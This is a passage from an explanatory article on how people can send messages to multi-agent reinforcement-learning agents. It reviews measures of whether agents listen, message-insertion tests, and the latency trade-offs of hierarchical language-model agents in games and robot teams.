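| RIGHT | 0.15 | 0.05 (−0.67) | 0.35 (+1.33) |
| UP | 0.15 | 0.10 (−0.33) | 0.15 (0) |
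| DOWN | 0.15 | 0.10 (−0.33) | 0.15 (0) |
| Stay | 0.05 | 0.05 (0) | 0.05 (0) |

"Prey West" makes LEFT 20 percentage points more likely, and "Prey East" does the same for RIGHT. The relative change is 0.40 for LEFT but 1.33 for RIGHT because the formula divides by the move's starting probability $p$. The relative change can therefore be at most $1/p - 1$, which is 1 for LEFT and about 5.7 for RIGHT. Even an agent that always went left after "Prey West" would score only 1, less than the 1.33 this agent scores for "Prey East".

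The relative change is also a poor measure of how reliable a word is. In the example, "Prey East" produces the larger relative change, but the agent then goes right only 35 per cent of the time, and left almost as often. After "Prey West" it goes left 70 per cent of the time. Someone who wants the agent to move in a particular direction would care about these final probabilities, which the researchers give in an appendix.

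Because the agent already tends to go left, "Prey West" may produce only a small relative change even when it works well. An agent that ignored the message would also show a small change, so a small change doesn't prove that the word works. Comparing "Prey West" with "Prey East" separates the two cases. In the example, LEFT has a probability of 0.70 after "Prey West" and 0.30 after "Prey East", while an agent that ignored messages would give it 0.50 after both.

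### Causal influence

Researchers can also summarise such tests in one number. Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, which measures how much one agent's message affects another agent's next move. The experimenter takes one situation, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and reads off the probabilities of its moves. The measure is the mutual information between message and move in that situation:

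$$\text{CIC} = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}.$$

Here $p(m)$ is how often the trained sender would send message $m$ in this situation, $p(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver makes move $a$ after receiving $m$, and $p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(a \mid m)$. The experimenter then averages the result over many situations.

For the invented agent above, suppose a sender is equally likely to send "Prey West" and "Prey East". Averaged over the two messages, the agent's move probabilities are 0.50 for LEFT, 0.20 for RIGHT, 0.125 each for UP and DOWN, and 0.05 for staying, and the influence is 0.11. An agent that ignored both messages would get 0. An agent that always went left after "Prey West" and right after "Prey East" would get $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible value for two equally likely messages. Unlike the relative change, this measure isn't inflated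 when a rare move becomes slightly less rare.

Lowe and colleagues applied it to the agents whose messages matched their own next moves. The table shows the results for 1,000 test games of each size.

| Moves per agent | Possible messages | Value if messages have no effect | Average value | Games within 2% of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
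| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

(By the formula, the value for messages without effect should be 0. The published values start from the logarithm of the number of messages instead, probably because of a slip in the normalisation, so only the distance above that starting point matters.)

In most games, therefore, which message an agent received made practically no difference. In the games with two moves, agents earned an average of 1.43 with working messages and 1.42 with random ones. The messages predicted the sender's moves almost as well when the researchers never trained the part of the network that produces them. The mutual information was 0.171 without that training and 0.202 with it.

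Inspecting the network's weights would not have revealed the problem. An agent can't respond to incoming messages if all the weights on them are zero, but in these agents those weights were about as large as the weights on the payoffs, which the agents did use.

Researchers still train agents to produce this kind of match between messages and moves. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an additional network learns to predict the sender's actions from its messages, and training increases the mutual information between messages and actions to help teammates coordinate. The designers discard the additional network after training. This method should make the messages useful to receivers, but high mutual information would not show that receivers act on them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2019 method that rewards the speaker for sending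 different messages in different situations and rewards the listener when the messages affect its behaviour.

The measure can understate how much influence a person on the channel could have, because $p(m)$ comes from the trained sender. If that sender almost never uses a word in a certain situation, the word barely counts, even if the receiver would respond strongly to it and a person might want to use it there. Giving every message the same weight would measure what a newcomer could achieve. The basic version also covers only the next move. For effects over many steps, Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages and following what the other agents do over a longer period.

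### What an inserted message can prove

When the experimenter changed the message and kept everything else the same, the agent's action probabilities changed, so the agent responds to the message.

Inserting a message gives stronger evidence than any log of normal play, in which two predators may go north together because both have seen the prey. The experimenter removes this doubt by picking the message without regard to what either agent sees. The experimenter can also compute a trained network's exact probabilities from the same view with and without the message, so chance does not affect the comparison.

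"Everything else" includes the agent's memory. LAMARL keeps earlier messages in memory, so an experimenter who tests "Prey North" and then "Prey South" has to reset the memory between them. Otherwise the second result would partly reflect the first message.

The experimenter also has to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of its arrival. In some of the studies that Lazaridou and Baroni review, agents passed on information through the number of turns they took, whatever their messages contained. An agent like that would react to any word after a silence. This can't explain LAMARL's results, at least for the words with a clear effect, because different words pushed the agents in different directions.

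Lowe and colleagues define listening so broadly that most agents with a channel meet the definition to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much the agents listen and when.

### A scene unlike training

An inserted message could change an agent's moves merely because the combination of inputs is unfamiliar, just as a trained network can fail when messages suddenly stop. The insertion test used a grid without prey, which the agents had never encountered in training.

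This objection is weaker than it looks for LAMARL. A predator sees at most 25 of the 324 cells (about 8 per cent), so predators must often have seen no prey in training. It was also normal for them to receive "Prey North" from a distant teammate at such moments. Many messages in training were probably empty, so the silence used for comparison was familiar too.

The direction of the response is further evidence that the agents were not just disrupted by strange inputs. A disrupted network might freeze or move at random, but it would be unlikely to go north after "Prey North" and south after "Prey South". The same reasoning supported the test with blended tokens, which really were new to the agents.

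The empty grid has a different drawback. The message was the only sign of prey, whereas in a real hunt an agent might see prey to the south when a person sends "Prey North". It might sensibly ignore the person, or abandon prey it could have caught. The test doesn't show which the agent would do, and probably overstates how strongly words steer agents that can also see prey. If the experimenters had let the agents act on the message for many steps, the scene would also have become less familiar, because the agents would have reached the north and found nothing there.

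### What an average hides

An agent can respond to every message and still show no response on average. Lowe and colleagues give an example from their games with random payoffs. One player always announces its next move truthfully, and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply to "1" is move 1 in some games and move 2 in others. Over many games, the two replies follow each announcement equally often, so a measure that pools the games shows no connection between message and reply, even though the second player bases every decision on the message.

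LAMARL's word "Center" could produce the same result. When agents receive "Prey Center", those north of the centre should go down, those south of it should go up, and those to the east and west should go left and right, respectively. If the agents start in all parts of the grid equally often, each of the four moves is correct a quarter of the time. The word would then appear to have no effect on the combined move counts, even if every agent obeyed it. Toquebiau and colleagues inserted only the four directions, for which this problem is milder but still present, because an agent already at the northern edge should not go further up after "Prey North". Their description of the test doesn't specify where the agents stood.

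Averages can also make a response seem more general than it is. Suppose an agent always goes north after "Prey North" in the southern half of the grid but ignores the word elsewhere. The average would show a moderate effect, and a person would be puzzled that the word works only some of the time.

The remedy is to measure the effect in each situation before averaging, as the causal influence measure does. Even then, the spread is worth checking. In the smallest games that Lowe and colleagues tested, the average was close to no effect, but about one game in ten was more than 2 per cent above it. The agents did respond to messages in some games, so a person who tried a message in one of those could get the wrong impression of the others. For LAMARL, a map of the grid showing the most likely move in each cell after each word would be more useful than a single set of bars.

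### The same word, used differently

An agent that responds to "Prey North" in every part of the grid may still interpret the phrase differently from a person. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that began with a language model trained on ordinary English and then played a picture game for reward. Although each word was still correct English, the agents came to interpret "Mike has a hat" as "Mike has a yellow hat" in a context where people would not draw that conclusion.

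In LAMARL, the captioning loss keeps the agents' own descriptions close to the oracle's, so this kind of drift is less likely in the messages they send. Their responses to incoming words are less constrained. A trained teammate sent "Prey North" only when a prey was in its view, so receivers could treat the phrase as certain and up to date. A person might use it for a guess or for something they noticed ten steps ago, and the agent has no way to tell either from a current sighting.

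The test also can't show whether the agents took the words as a report or a command, since either reading would make UP more likely. The northern edge of the grid could settle this in the same way as the wall in front of the hunter, and so could two other insertions. The first is a message that there is a prey in the north, sent when the agent has just seen another in the south. It should affect the agent less as a report than as an order to go north. The second is "Prey North" from one teammate and "Prey West" from another, since an agent that takes both as reports might go to the nearer place.

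Experiments on the sender would also be useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the environment and the message in turn and observing how each affects the other. An experimenter can test signalling by moving a prey and checking whether the sender's words change, and test listening by changing the words and checking whether the receiver's moves change.

Toquebiau and colleagues expect interaction between people and such agents to be "rather straightforward", since the agents use a language that people defined. Choosing a message should be easy, without a map, a panel of buttons or a translator. But the oracle described only what an agent could see, so a person can tell the predators where a prey is but has no words to ask them to wait, split up or disregard the last message.

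## Free-form messages to agents that must act quickly

A large language model could interpret requests that LAMARL's six words can't express, however the person phrased them, but it may take seconds to respond while the agents have to keep moving. A small trained policy chooses a move almost immediately, but it responds sensibly only to messages like those used in its training.

Designers can combine the strengths of both in two main ways. They can compress each sentence into a few numbers and give those numbers to a small policy as an extra input, or they can use a language model to choose a goal and leave the individual moves to a faster program.

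### How long a language model takes

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested four agents in Overcooked, a video game in which a person and an AI player cook soups together against deadlines, each making about three moves a second. The researchers timed how long each agent took to respond to a command by choosing a task, such as "Chop Lettuce", and how long it took to make each move.

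| What controls the agent | From command to first task | Per move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 chooses tasks | 4.16 s | 0.61 s |
| Llama 2, a smaller model, chooses tasks | 2.30 s | 0.28 s |
| Both models together | 1.07 s | 0.08 s |
| Llama 2 chooses every move | Not applicable | 0.71 s |

With GPT-3.5 alone, the game advances about 12 moves before the agent has chosen a task. The agent in the last row often got stuck and missed every order. These models date from 2023, so the exact times are out of date, but any agent that waits for a language model faces the same problem whenever the game is faster than the model.

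The combined agent sends each command to both models at once. Llama 2 starts acting on the person's exact words while GPT-3.5 interprets them, for example by inferring that "one more" means one more chopped tomato. Llama 2 then switches to GPT-3.5's clearer version. Llama 2 chooses from 21 tasks, and a handwritten script turns each task into moves.

Llama 2 gives each task $a$ a probability $P(a)$, and the researchers gave each task a value $V(a)$ for how much it helps the team's score. The agent picks the task with the highest

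$$\log P(a) + \alpha V(a).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small while a command is unfinished and larger once GPT-3.5 classifies it as finished. Suppose the person has asked for tomatoes. "Chop Tomato" has a probability of 0.7 and a value of 0, and "Serve Soup" has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are −0.36 and −1.30, so the agent chops the tomato. With $\alpha = 3$, they are −0.36 and 0.70, so it serves the soup. If GPT-3.5 wrongly classifies the command as finished, the agent may abandon it even though both models interpreted it correctly.

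The researchers wrote 30 commands and tested each five times, counting a command as a success if the agent completed it within a minute at least three times. The combined agent succeeded with all ten commands that named a quantity, nine of ten hints (such as a warning that an order was about to expire) and seven of ten ambiguous requests. GPT-3.5 alone also succeeded with seven of the ambiguous requests, but took about 40 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the combined agent, with failures counted as 60 seconds. Llama 2 alone succeeded with only three. GPT-3.5 was therefore needed to understand vague requests, and the faster parts helped the agent carry them out in time.

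Sixty volunteers then played with the agents. They could speak during the game or pause it to type. Averaged over four kitchens, teams with the combined agent scored about 116 points, compared with 81 for Llama 2 alone and 69 for GPT-3.5 alone. The gap was largest in a kitchen where a wall separated the players and neither could finish an order without the other. There, teams with the combined agent averaged 100 points, compared with 33 for teams with GPT-3.5.

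These scores don't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the combined agent did better even without them. The agent's moves came from a script, which Liu and colleagues suggested replacing with a policy trained to reach given goals, but they did not test one.

### Compressing a sentence into a few numbers

Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) removed the large language model from the decision loop in *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a short workshop paper published in *ToM4AI 2026*. The paper gives the example of warning a robot not to turn left because a child has just stepped out. The robot has to understand the warning however the person phrases it, and quickly enough to act on it.

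They prepared the messages as follows:

1. A language model writes many phrasings of the messages an agent might send in the task.
2. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, turns each phrasing into a long vector.
3. A variational autoencoder learns to compress these vectors. One network reduces the long vector to a short one, and another tries to rebuild the original.

(The abstract describes the data as communication logs from agents powered by language models, while the method section describes only a request for phrasings.) In its usual form, a variational autoencoder minimises

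$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $x$ is the sentence's vector, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version and $z$ is the short vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second keeps the short vectors close together around zero, so that small changes in $z$ usually make only small changes in the rebuilt sentence vector.

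The researchers then trained a small policy by reinforcement learning, adding the short vector to its ordinary observations and keeping the encoder fixed. When a new message arrives, only Sentence-BERT, the encoder and the policy have to run.

The system was tested on two tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land without entering danger zones that it can't see, and the messages describe where the zones are. In Merge, a car has to avoid traffic joining the road, and the messages give the side another vehicle is coming from. The encoder compressed each message to two numbers for the lander and 32 for the car. A rule-based program sent all the messages, which were always correct. According to the published pseudocode, it sent one at every step, so a landing could involve up to 600 messages. A person would probably warn the lander once and then stop, and the policy was not trained for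 steps without messages.

| Task | Score with messages | Score without | Effect size (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | −3.36 | −7.40 | 0.47 |
| Merge | 18.17 | 13.98 | 0.31 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but scores varied a lot from episode to episode. If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen landing with messages would beat a randomly chosen one without them about 63 per cent of the time. For the car, the figure would be 59 per cent.

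The only baseline was an agent that received no messages, so the results mainly confirm that an agent does better when it is told about dangers it can't see. A policy that received a simple code for "left" or "right" might have done just as well. Testing one would show how much accepting free-form English reduces performance.

Srikanth and colleagues report that the policies also coped with wordings that were not in their training. This is the most useful result for a person who wants to write freely, but the paper gives no separate scores for familiar and new wordings, so we can't tell how much unfamiliar wording lowers performance. The new wordings also described familiar situations, since the researchers left new arrangements of danger zones to future work. A person might well want to send a message with no counterpart in training, such as "the zone on the left has gone".

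The paper also reports no response times, although speed is its main argument. The system is very likely faster than a large language model, because all its parts are much smaller. But without measurements, nobody can tell whether it would be fast enough for a robot near a child.

### Turning a sentence into a subgoal

Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, kept the language model but gave it a less frequent job. Their team consists of two drones and two ground robots, which search a simulated disaster area for victims. An operator might tell them to prioritise victims near a collapsed factory, avoid a chemical spill in the north and send the drones ahead to map escape routes. The system handles such an update in four stages:

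1. A language model turns the sentence $v$ into structured features $C = L(v)$, such as a hazard in the north and a high priority for the factory.
2. A shared workspace combines these features with the robots' observations and a weighted list of priorities.
3. A high-level policy $\pi_\Omega$ uses the workspace to choose a strategy, such as reconnaissance, victim search or hazard avoidance.
4. Each robot's own trained policy $\pi_{\omega_i}$ turns the strategy into moves.

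The language model runs only when the surroundings change significantly or the operator intervenes. Between those runs, the robots' own policies choose their moves, so the robots don't have to wait for the language model at every step.

The researchers compared this system with one that had the same kind of hierarchy but no language model. With the language model, nearly 90 per cent of high-level goals matched the operator's intent, compared with about 60 per cent without it. The robots avoided marked hazards in just over 70 per cent of episodes, up from about 55 per cent. They also adapted to 70 to 72 per cent of the operator's updates, up from about 50 per cent, usually within one or two decisions.

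Ravanbakhsh and Moradi counted a team as having adapted if it adjusted its strategy within a small number of steps after an update. They don't say how many steps or who judged the change. If any change counted, a team could count as having adapted even if it switched to the wrong strategy.

The 50 per cent for the system without a language model suggests that something like this happened. A team that can't read an update can follow it only by coincidence, for example because a drone finds the same hazard by itself, unless the update reaches it in some other form. Suppose coincidence would also have produced the right result half the time in the full system. If the language model caused a change in a fraction $p$ of cases, then

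$$p + (1 - p) \times 0.5 = 0.71,$$

which gives $p = 0.42$. On this assumption, the operator's words made the difference in only about four updates out of ten. The researchers describe the adaptation as "immediate", but that fits only the updates that worked. In 28 to 30 per cent of cases, the team did not adapt within the time allowed.

These updates also probably didn't come from people. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi write that human operators injected instructions during the episodes, but they don't describe any participants or report how many instructions anyone sent. They trained each system for 2,000 episodes in each of 20 runs, or 40,000 episodes for each system, so a program likely supplied at least most of the instructions. Without the number of instructions, readers also can't tell whether chance explains the gap of 21 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap that large with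 20 updates per system, but would be very unlikely to with several hundred.

"One or two decisions" can't be converted into seconds, because Ravanbakhsh and Moradi don't name the language model or report its response time, and a simulation can pause while the model runs. A real drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover about 42 metres in the 4.16 seconds that GPT-3.5 needed in the kitchen. Ravanbakhsh and Moradi list among their baselines a language model that plans for the whole team without reinforcement learning. Comparing against it would have been the best test of whether trained policies solve the speed problem, but their published comparisons include only the two systems without language.

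The complete system also rescued 88 to 92 per cent of victims, compared with 65 to 70 per cent without the language model. Some of this gain may come from the instructions, which can include information about victims and hazards the robots haven't found. Performance fell to about 62 per cent of its normal level when the researchers removed language, and to about 55 per cent when they removed the shared workspace. Losing the workspace was therefore more damaging, although the researchers describe the loss of language as worse.

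### Where the person's meaning can get lost

Suppose a person tells a ground robot, "Wait at the factory until the drone has checked the roof."

| Stage | What might go wrong | How the person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The short vector is almost the same as for "Go to the factory" | Only from the robot's behaviour |
| Choice of subgoal | The list includes "search for victims" but not "wait" | By reading the chosen subgoal, if the screen shows it |
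| Execution | The robot waits but leaves before the drone has finished | Only from the robot's behaviour |

Compression is risky because the autoencoder learns to rebuild sentences and may lose details that matter for the task. "Danger on the left" and "danger on the right" differ by one word, while two warnings about the left may differ in length, tone and almost every word. With only two numbers, the encoder may preserve these differences in style but lose the difference between left and right, which the policy can't then recover. The lander's higher scores suggest that its encoder kept enough about the danger zones to be useful. An experimenter could test this directly by swapping "left" and "right" in a message and checking whether the lander changes course.

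A language model that chooses subgoals is more likely to interpret the whole sentence correctly, but it has to express the meaning as a subgoal from a fixed list. A designer can add "wait" to the list if the robots also learn to carry it out. Because people can read subgoals, the robot could also display its choice and let the person correct it before the robot moves far. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which a language model assigns tasks to several robots and accepts corrections, interruptions and new commands at any time.

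A correct subgoal can still fail because it arrives too late. In the Overcooked games with volunteers, only 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's attempts to serve a soup were useful, while all of the combined agent's attempts were. Liu and colleagues explain that some of GPT-3.5's choices were wrong from the start and others became impossible while the model was still working. In Ravanbakhsh and Moradi's study, nearly 90 per cent of goals matched the operator's intent, but the team adapted to only about 71 per cent of updates. Some failures may therefore occur after the subgoal stage or during changes of plan. The two measures cover different situations, however, so recording the features, subgoal and moves after each update would better locate the failures.

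Some systems bypass the trained policy. Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, trained three simulated firefighting planes and used a language model to turn written strategies into tasks. Each task names a plane and a target location. A program then steers the plane there, overriding its policy for up to 300 steps. A second language model stood in for the person, and the interventions took place during training, so the study did not test people instructing agents that had finished training.

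Letting people write freely is of little use if the system can act on only a small part of what they write. Here, the language model loses much of a message's meaning when it turns the message into a task. A strategy such as "drop water ahead of the fire" becomes just a location, and by default the plane keeps its water during the intervention. With the language model Pharia as the translator, planes that received free-form strategies averaged 372 points, compared with 238 for planes without any intervention. But a simple rule that sent planes to the nearest fire averaged 438.

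### Learning what a person wants by watching

An agent can avoid the delay of language by inferring the task from the person's behaviour. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents, a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a five-by-five grid. Only the principal knew which of two kinds to collect, and the two could not send each other messages. Each correct object earned both agents a point and each wrong one lost them a point, so the assistant had to watch the principal and work out what it was collecting.

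In one version, the principal lost points whenever it moved. The assistant learned to recognise the target from a single move, or even from the principal's decision to stand still, and then did most of the collecting. In another version, each agent could see only the cells next to it, and the two developed what was in effect a question and answer without any tokens. When the assistant was unsure about an object, it moved into the principal's view, and the principal stepped closer only if the object was worth collecting.

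Ten people then took the principal's place, each with a different trained assistant. They played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, in a version where the targets were lemons or plums.

| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 |
| Trained principal alone | 3.9 |
| Person alone | 3.8 |

The gain from 3.8 to 4.2 was statistically significant, because the researchers compared each person's scores with and without help. In 12 per cent of the games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the remaining games, people and their assistants averaged 4.7 points, about the same as the trained pairs. The assistants could therefore work with a person perfectly well once they had identified the target. (Leaving out the failed games flatters the human teams a little, since the trained pairs' average includes any failures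 of their own.)

This is convenient for the person, who can start on the task without composing a message or learning a code. But their moves had to convey only one bit, lemons or plums. It would be much harder to show by moving that a distant area is dangerous, or that the robot should wait until a drone has finished. The assistant may also treat every move as a message, so a person who walks past a plum on the way to a lemon could accidentally mislead it.

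Agents can develop private codes even without the channel. Woodward and colleagues found that in one version of the game, trained pairs tended to start every episode by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. This made agents from different runs less compatible, much as arbitrary colour hints do in Hanabi. The researchers suggest training each assistant with many different partners, so that it learns to follow behaviour that doesn't depend on one partner's habits.
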